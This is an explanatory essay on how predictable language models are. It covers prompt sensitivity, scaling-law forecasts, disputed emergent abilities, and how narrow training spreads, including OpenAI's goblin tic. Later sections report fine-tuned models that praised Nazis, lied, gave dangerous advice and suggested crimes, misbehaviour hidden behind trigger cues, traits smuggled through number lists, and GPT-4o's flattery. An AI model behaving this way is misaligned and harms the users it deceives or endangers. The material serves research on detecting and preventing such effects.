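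Some researchers think the problem is largely bad marking. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. Under rigid scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on one science test ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. This is a strong objection to the more dramatic claims about average scores, but a weaker one to claims about individual questions. When human annotators marked a sample of the answers, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates.

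A steady average can hide changes in individual answers. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on pairs of equivalent logic problems and reports 70% accuracy on the originals and 72% on the reworded versions. The model got exactly one of the two problems right in 32.9% of the pairs, but the averages were close because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

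Worst-case scores also need careful interpretation, because small error rates add up over many rewordings. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, scored 93.4% on a school maths test, but only 38.2% when it had to get every rewording of a problem right. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each of 20 wordings correctly would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. Thakur and colleagues also used language models, with no human check, to confirm that the rewordings were equivalent, so faulty rewordings may have caused some of the failures.

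### Repeatable is not the same as predictable

A model gives the same answer to the same prompt every time if the random draw is switched off and He's fix is in place. The answer is then repeatable but still not predictable, because nobody knows what it will be before the first run. Even a rephrased prompt has to be run before anyone knows its answer. Cryptographic hash functions, which turn any file into a short string of digits, are an extreme example. They always give the same output for the same file, but they are designed so that nobody can foresee it without doing the calculation.

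A model can also be predictable without being repeatable. The 1,000 answers about Feynman included 80 different texts, but all gave the same date of birth. A developer who has sampled a prompt many times may know the spread of answers well but not which one will come next. For an untried prompt, the developer has no such sample and would need another guide, perhaps the model's internal activity.

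Randomness is therefore not the main disagreement among the three views of predictability. Engineers can already remove it if they accept slower servers, but they still wouldn't know how the model would respond to inputs nobody has tested. Repeatability mostly helps developers find the cause of a failure. If the failure recurs every time, they can change one thing in the prompt and see whether the failure goes away.

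## Whether the abilities of a larger model can be foreseen

Scaling laws predict a larger model's average loss far better than its specific skills, such as adding numbers or writing working programs. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether such skills appear without warning or only seem to because of how people measure them.

### What a scaling law predicts

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used scaling law. In its usual notation, it is

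L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to small training runs. If α were 0.3, each tenfold increase in the number of weights would roughly halve the A term, since 10^0.3 is about 2.

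The open research project Marin used small models to predict the final loss of a model with 25 billion weights, and registered the forecast in advance. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast was right to within 0.2% and took 1/300 as much computing power as training the large model.

Small runs can also mislead. The first influential scaling laws for language models, published in 2020, implied that developers should increase the number of weights much faster than the amount of text. Developers followed this and gave their models too little text, until a 2022 study found that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues showed how easily such errors can arise by training models with as few as 4 million weights and varying settings such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't fit a reliable law. With 64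 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a badly tuned small model can make the benefit of size look bigger or smaller than it is.

Even a perfect forecast of loss is not enough to predict individual skills. Loss is an average that may hardly change when one skill changes a lot, and the formula has no term for a particular skill such as arithmetic. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss end up with the same abilities, but a developer still has to train one of those models to find out what the abilities are.

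### Skills that seemed to appear suddenly

Ganguli and colleagues collected the best-known early examples of sudden improvement. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. Every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion weights scored below 30% on it, but the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

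Ganguli and colleagues also ran their own experiment on a use that nobody had planned for. Their data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and recorded whether each person reoffended. They gave language models of various sizes each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, and asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. Each prompt included 50 worked examples. They chose this task because they think nobody should use a language model for it.

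The models became more accurate with size. The largest, with 52 billion weights, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% achieved by COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It was also biased. When the prompt gave the defendant's race, the model was 2.21 times as likely to wrongly flag Black people who did not reoffend as white people who did not. The ratio was 1.5 when the prompt left race out, and 1.92 for COMPAS. The data contain errors, and other measures of fairness can give different results. Ganguli and colleagues saw no clear trend with size, for instance, when they compared overall accuracy for the two groups.

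In this experiment, the bias ratio rose smoothly once models reached about 12 billion weights. Although the experiment is often grouped with the arithmetic results, it is better evidence that developers can overlook a harmful use than that abilities arrive without warning. The same researchers also asked models to predict how people would rate films. The error shrank so regularly with model size that they could extend the trend, which implied that a model would need 800 trillion weights to match the best specialised system.

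### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

By 2022 researchers were using the term "emergent abilities" for skills, such as three-digit addition, that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps in performance come from how the tests are scored.

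Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

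If the rows are four models of increasing size, a researcher who looked only at the last column would conclude that the smallest model can't do the task and that the ability appears only in larger models. But the middle column shows that the smallest model already gets half of each answer right. A small test makes the problem worse, because a model with a 0.1% success rate has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. Mistakes aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but assuming that they are produces curves much like the published ones.

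Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the scoring method can make a model's abilities seem to improve suddenly. They used the GPT-3 family, with multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the models seemed to improve suddenly on the longer answers. When the researchers scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed changing to correct each answer, the models improved smoothly. With all-or-nothing scoring but many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

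"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. Over 92% of the reported cases appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The paper also describes creating a jump on purpose by changing the scoring. Image models that got steadily better at recognising handwritten characters seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when they got credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly.

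This seems to explain only part of the jump in GPT-3's addition scores. If each answer has three digits, and the model gets each digit right or wrong independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. Digit accuracy therefore rises less sharply than answer accuracy, but still steeply.

Gopher's MMLU result needs a slightly different explanation, since each answer is a single choice. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 24% and a wrong one 26% gets no credit, but a small shift in probability would earn it full credit. This would produce a jump in the average over thousands of questions only if many answers changed from wrong to right at about the same model size.

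In an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". That is stronger than the paper, which says that some of the abilities claimed so far appear to be mirages, and that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### What the scoring argument leaves open

People often need the whole answer to be right. One wrong digit makes an invoice total wrong, and one wrong token can stop a program from running. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about forecasts that replace accuracy with the probability of the correct answer. This measure detects progress in small models, but it is "not the metric of interest".

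A developer could try to forecast the smooth measure and then convert it into a forecast for complete answers, but the table shows that small errors grow in the conversion. If the forecast is 0.9 per token and the true value is 0.95, the forecast for complete answers is 35% when the true figure is 60%. So the jump could surprise the developer even if it is an effect of scoring.

Some skills improve abruptly even when they are scored with continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tracked models during training on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval. They measured accuracy, the probability given to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is the squared error in the probabilities. On all three, the models improved only after their pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. Du and colleagues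 therefore proposed defining an emergent ability by pretraining loss instead of model size.

Scaling laws predict a model's loss well, so once researchers know the loss threshold for a skill, they can work out roughly which future models will cross it. But they can't find that threshold by studying models that haven't reached it.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks that still show breaks, including modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) and translation into phonetic symbols. It also questions the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench. A series of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below their threshold for emergence, even though the last jump is 70 points. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several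 continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, which would be hard to attribute to a single badly chosen score.

A separate objection is that some of these abilities may not be new skills. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes research by Lu and colleagues that attributes them to memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is a model's capacity to learn a task from examples in the prompt. If so, forecasters should perhaps focus more on in-context learning than on each separate task.

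The mirage argument explains many of the early examples, probably including most of those in BIG-Bench. It doesn't show that every skill improves gradually, and it doesn't by itself let developers predict the scores they care about.

### When larger models do worse

Both sides of this dispute assume that larger models do better. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest, described in *Inverse Scaling*, to find tasks on which larger models do worse. They received 99 entries and awarded prizes to 11.

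One winning task asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistakes. Given "larger language models will follow prios over directions", small models usually copied "prios", while larger ones more often corrected it to "priors". McKenzie and colleagues think this happens because larger models rely more on patterns from their training text, even when the prompt tells them to do something else. They suspect that in other tasks, models imitated faulty reasoning in the training text, did an easier task that resembled the real one, or learned the wrong pattern from examples in the prompt.

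Several of these trends later reversed. When researchers tested Google's larger PaLM models, performance on some of the winning tasks fell at first and then recovered, in a U-shaped curve. On a task about ignoring instructions hidden in the input, performance improved at first and then got worse. GPT-4 still corrected a misspelling that it should have copied.

The contest can't show how common such trends are, because the organisers were looking for them. The reversals matter more to forecasters than the original finding, because anyone who had extended the early curves would have got both the direction and the size of the change wrong.

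### Forecasting test scores from small models

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

Details of the experiment mattered too. Scores on a common-sense test followed a clean curve in one set of experiments but rose and fell in another, though both sets included models trained on the same body of text. The two sets differed in the models' architecture and the number of answer choices, among other things.

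Researchers at Apple got much better results with models that they had trained themselves in a consistent way. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from computing power, with the formula

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is the amount of computation used in training. As C grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches 100%. They fitted A and α separately for each of 12 benchmarks, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation. The average error was 2 percentage points. The worst result was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

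Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those results were too erratic to fit. This is statistically reasonable, but it means the method works only once an ability has begun to show. A developer can use it to predict how far a visible skill will improve, but not to foresee a skill that no small model has.

A curve can fit past results closely and still predict later ones badly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used the early part of a training run to predict accuracy 18 times further on. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, a curve based on loss fitted the early results closely but overestimated later accuracy by about 9 points. A measure designed around the task was off by 0.3 points. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the curves with a small neural network instead of a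 fixed formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve.

Van Adrichem and colleagues try to solve the harder case, where small models score almost nothing, by giving those models hints. In one version the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution, and in another it includes the whole solution with some of the words hidden. A model that never solves a problem alone may solve it when given half the solution, and a slightly better model will need less.

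In its simplest form, their formula is

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

Here C is the logarithm (base 10) of the computation used in training, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The three β values come from fitting the formula to small models at many levels of help. If β₂ were four times β₁, showing a model half the solution (H = 0.5) would have the same effect as adding two units to C, which means using 100 times as much computation. To forecast a large model's ordinary score, the researchers put in its value of C and set H to zero. Their full version adds a floor and a ceiling, since accuracy can stay flat for a long time before it starts to rise.

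Across five families of models and three difficult tests, the forecasts from hints had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law. In the most extreme case, the standard method used two small Qwen2.5 models to predict that a larger one would score nearly 100% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The larger model scored 12%, and the forecast from hints was off by 3 points.

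For Marin's Delphi models, Van Adrichem and colleagues used a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. Using models that scored 2% or less on GSM8K, they predicted the score of a model trained with 1,000 times more computation to within 3 percentage points. The actual score was 25.9%, and the prediction from a standard scaling law was 13 points too low.

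This is good evidence that a score near zero can contain information about how larger models will perform. But the method needs a worked solution to every problem, so it can't yet be used to predict much about open-ended skills such as persuasion. Delphi was the only one of the five model families that developers had built for this kind of study, and its results depended on training several copies of most models. With one copy at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

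### What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning change

Delphi's developers stopped after pretraining, but commercial developers go on to post-training, which can change a score a great deal. *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* describes training the largest Delphi model by reinforcement learning on hard competition problems. The model's average reward rose from about 4% to about 29% during training. Even an accurate forecast for the pretrained model would not have covered this increase. The outcome also depended on settings that a pretraining law leaves out, such as the sampling temperature. When the developers raised it above about 0.5, the model succeeded too rarely to learn much.

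*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a formula based on a model's size and the amount of pretraining to predict how the model will improve during reinforcement learning. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million weights, then hid the results for one size and predicted them from the others. They also got low errors on two sizes that they hadn't used to fit the formula. They warn that forecasts for models with 1 or 2 billion weights could be at least as inaccurate as those for the hidden 680-million-weight models, and even 2 billion weights is small for a commercial model.

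Reasoning at length complicates forecasts further, because a score then depends on how much the model writes before it answers as well as on its weights. A forecast based on short answers would have missed GPT-3's improvement when prompts asked it to write out its reasoning. Some effects of using more computation to answer follow a pattern. Krajewski and colleagues predicted how often a model would solve a programming problem at least once in a given number of attempts, with an average error of 2.8 points. However, repeated attempts are simpler than one long chain of reasoning because each attempt starts afresh.

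The forecasts from hints are somewhat encouraging here, because four of the five families were Qwen and Gemma models that had already gone through post-training. Overall, reinforcement learning has made forecasts from pretraining alone less useful. Researchers have recovered some of the lost accuracy by fitting new curves to the later stages, but mostly on models much smaller than the ones companies sell.

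### What would settle the dispute

In most of these studies, researchers set aside existing results and checked whether their formula would have predicted them. This is a reasonable test, but it lets researchers try several formulas and report the one that worked. A developer could run a more convincing test by publishing forecasts of particular skills before training a model, as Marin did for loss.

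The forecasts would need to cover tasks on which every smaller model scores close to zero, with credit given only for complete answers. They should describe the abilities, after post-training, of a model trained with at least 100 times more computation than the models used to make the forecasts. Each should include a margin of error. Outsiders should choose some of the tasks, so that the developer can't pick only those that suit the method. Some forecasts should be that the model will fail, because a method that always predicts improvement would look good on any list of skills that did improve.

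If forecasts like these were repeatedly right to within a few points, developers could prepare for the abilities, and it would matter much less whether anyone called them emergent. Bowman would be right that a company buys a mystery box when it trains a larger model if the forecasts kept missing sharp rises that no partial score or hint had revealed. Even perfect forecasts would cover only the tasks someone had thought to list, and few people would have thought to include predicting reoffending.

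## Why training on one behaviour changes others

Training a model to behave differently in one situation often changes how it behaves in others. OpenAI rewarded playful language in one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, and ChatGPT began mentioning goblins to people who had never chosen that personality. Researchers trained another model to write insecure code, and it went on to praise Nazis. There are now a few methods for forecasting such side effects before training, but none reliably predicts their size.

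### How an update spreads

All of a language model's answers depend on the same weights, so changing the weights to improve one kind of answer can affect any other. In a payroll program, by contrast, a programmer can rewrite the overtime routine without changing the rest of the program.

In each training step, the training program nudges every weight in whichever direction makes the training answer more likely. Let g be the list of those nudges, one for each weight, and let h be the list that would make some other answer, to some other prompt, more likely. After a small step of size η, the logarithm of the other answer's probability changes by roughly

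η × (g₁h₁ + g₂h₂ + g₃h₃ + …)

In a model with only two weights, making "goblin" more likely in a playful answer might mean changing the weights by 3 and 1, while making it more likely in a plain answer might mean changing them by 2 and −1. Multiplying the two changes for each weight and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. Because the sum is positive, training on the playful answer also makes "goblin" more likely in the plain one. If the changes for the plain answer were 1 and −3, the sum would be zero, and a small training step on the playful answer would have almost no effect on the plain one. With billions of weights, the sum is seldom exactly zero. Developers could calculate it for any answer they thought to check, but it approximates only the effect of a small step, and training takes thousands of steps.

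Training examples also usually fit more than one rule. Suppose a company trains a model on conversations in which the model declines to criticise a rival's products. The model might learn to avoid criticising that rival, to avoid criticising any company, or to avoid giving opinions. All three rules fit every example, so the examples don't indicate which one the company intended.

The rule a model learns can depend on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were meant to have, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical training on the examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed.

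### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually detailed account of a side effect in a commercial product. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look especially alarming at the time.

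Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a personality users could choose. Its system prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

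The system prompt explained some of this, but not why the habit was growing from one release to the next. OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same tasks. The comparison pointed to one reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures, which no one had intended. Presumably a goblin metaphor is one way of sounding playful, so the signal rewarded the metaphors along with the style.

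OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but over the course of training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. The habit then grew stronger because some answers from reinforcement learning were reused as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to copy them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

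OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. For Codex, OpenAI instead added an instruction to the system prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant.

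The evidence that the goblin habit spread from training on the Nerdy personality is good but indirect. It consists mainly of two rates that rose together and a later model that had the habit without the personality. OpenAI describes no comparison run with the reward removed, which would have been the most direct test. OpenAI was also lucky that the habit could be tracked by counting the word "goblin", whereas no single word identified the flattery that GPT-4o picked up in April 2025.

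### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a more worrying kind of spread, which they called emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, and "emergent" here doesn't refer to the model's size. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

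The best-known rate, about 20% of answers, comes from eight questions that the researchers chose afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate, and it is still high for a model whose new training examples were all about programming. Rates can be lower in other models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports 2.1% to 4.8% for a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights, depending on the prompt format.

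Betley and colleagues also trained one control model on secure code and another on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither model became misaligned on the tests they used. So the insecure code apparently was not enough by itself to cause misalignment. It also mattered that the assistant gave the code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

Researchers at OpenAI then found the same effect outside programming. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused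 slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), someone asks for ten ways to make money quickly. The original GPT-4o began with freelance work. After training on bad advice about cars, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate answers had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. A reward, unlike an example answer, can't contain hidden hints about how a malicious assistant talks. Wang and colleagues concluded that the training probably drew on something already present in the model.

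### Why wrong answers might bring out a villain

One explanation is that the training strengthens a persona, a type of character that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. A model trained on much of the web can continue the words of a patient teacher or of a swindler. An assistant that gives people flawed code without telling them resembles the swindler more, so strengthening the swindler persona is an easy way to make the training answers more likely. This would also strengthen the swindler's other habits.

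Bayes' rule roughly illustrates how quickly this could happen. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the speaker is a helpful assistant and a 1% chance that it is a malicious one. The helpful one adds an unrequested security flaw in 5% of answers and the malicious one in 90%. One flawed answer raises the probability that the speaker is malicious from 1% to 15%, and a second raises it to 77%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both speakers would supply it equally often, and the probability would stay at 1%. Training doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but the calculation is consistent with the results of both original controls.

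Wang and colleagues looked for such personas among 2.1 million features in GPT-4o. They picked out about 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers, then artificially strengthened or weakened each one. Ten strongly influenced misalignment. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

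A rival explanation is that further training erodes the good behaviour a model learned in post-training. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the models that started out best aligned deteriorated most, which fits this idea. However, Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Erosion is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, since that model had so little good behaviour to lose. Both explanations may be partly right. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that training on bad data also weakens some features, and that reactivating certain of these can realign a misaligned model.

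None of this explains why the model doesn't learn the narrow rule, "write insecure code and otherwise behave". In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite evidence from Soligo and colleagues that models learn the broad solution, misbehaving generally, much more easily than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer a model towards a narrow solution by changing the learning rate schedule while training it on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that behaved clearly better than others that had learned the training data equally well.

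### How common it is, and whether it can be undone

Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned both times, and each has more than 200 billion weights. Another three showed the effect in one of two runs. In one test, the models had to finish a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. DeepSeek trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

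Size isn't a firm threshold, though. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after training on data chosen to produce the effect cleanly.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned in other ways. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping training earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the models' skill at writing insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore regard the problem as largely one of overtraining.

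A small amount of further training appears to reverse this kind of misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to about 0.1%. Training it instead on the same number of examples of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%.

But models that pass such tests may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers replaced the road trip in the prompt "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" with a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

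The same pattern appeared with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test. The rate was 25% when the model was told in the system prompt to format its answers as a Python string. Models could still misbehave in response to such cues after further training on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation, far more than the 120 that had seemed to be enough.

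This also changes how to read the educational control. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the educational examples do give some misaligned answers if the system prompt mentions teaching a class on cybersecurity. The educational framing at least partly tied the bad behaviour to a cue that the original tests didn't include. Early stopping might hide the problem in the same way. Schreiber and Goldstein found that their early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained version under hostile prompts, but their early-stopped DeepSeek did not.

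### Traits that pass through numbers

Developers can search the training data for insecure code or goblins. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is harder to guard against because the data contain no visible trace of the trait the model picks up.

1. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
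2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers that remain, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed between models only if they shared an origin, such as two copies of the same base model. One hypothesis is that a model's weights tie unrelated tokens together. A teacher's preference for cats would then slightly change which digits it outputs, and training a student with the same ties on those digits would strengthen the student's preference for cats. A model with a different origin would have different ties. The matter isn't settled, since *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found transfer across different models,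 and other work suggesting that such ties aren't necessary.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile and depends on a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original table of weights, W₀, as it is and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α / r)BA

B and A are narrow tables, r (the rank) is their width, and α sets the strength of the correction. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million. In the open models that Nief and colleagues tested, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened when the rank was too high or too low, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

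How much of the teacher's preference the student picked up also depended on the system prompt. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. In another version, the system prompt used in training called the model ChatGPT. After that training, the model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers with the ChatGPT prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's own prompt.

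These results make subliminal learning look less like a general threat, at least in small open models. But Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them. If the effect does occur, filtering every creature word out of a dataset, as OpenAI did, would not block a trait that passes through other words.

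### Forecasting side effects before training

Interpretability researchers hope to spot such effects by examining how a model processes the data before they train on it. One tool is Anthropic's persona vectors, from 2025, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, such as a tendency to flatter. Researchers find a trait's vector by taking the average activity during answers that show the trait and subtracting the average during answers that don't. They can then check whether the model's activity shifts in that direction as it processes a set of training data. Someone has to name the trait first, so this method would have caught the fondness for goblins only if a developer had thought to look for it.

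Wang, Xu and colleagues tried to forecast behaviour from the training data alone. They run the untrained model on each training example and record its internal activity at the last token. The average of these records, h, serves as a summary of the dataset. They then ask the same model test questions while adding a multiple of the summary to its activity a:

a′ = a + αh

α controls how strongly the summary affects the model. The method takes the share of answers that mention, say, Ronald Reagan as its forecast of how often the model will name him after training. For Qwen3-14B, it needed about 450 seconds of processor time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for the training itself.

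They tested it on data that looked harmless but, like the lists of numbers, shifted a model's preferences. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o could detect anything in the data. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
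| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are quite good. The forecast for Reagan has the right direction but is much too low, since the model names him almost every time. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the forecast for pandas was 23.2% and the result was 63.4%.

The New York forecast was wrong even about the direction, because the method missed that training of any kind lowered the figure. Training on ordinary data, with no hidden preference, lowered it further than the biased data did, to 0.8%. The biased data therefore pushed the model towards New York by comparison, but this effect was much smaller than the general drop.

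These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried a range of values for α and reported the best result, but a developer who hadn't yet trained the model wouldn't know which value would give it. A developer can't simply raise α to predict a larger effect, because the model began to produce nonsense at a setting of about 3. The training sets also consisted entirely of biased examples, whereas a real one would mix them with ordinary data.

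The method hasn't really been tested on emergent misalignment either. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of hostile prompts before training, 45.4% after training on insecure code and 47.85% after training on secure code. Emergent misalignment would require insecure code to raise the rate more than secure code does, so there was no such effect to predict.

Zhang and colleagues investigated which questions a model would answer badly after narrow training. The model's internal activity on each question before training accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in its later scores. But they fitted the formula relating activity to scores using models that had already gone through the training, so a developer couldn't use it in advance without such scores from a comparable model.

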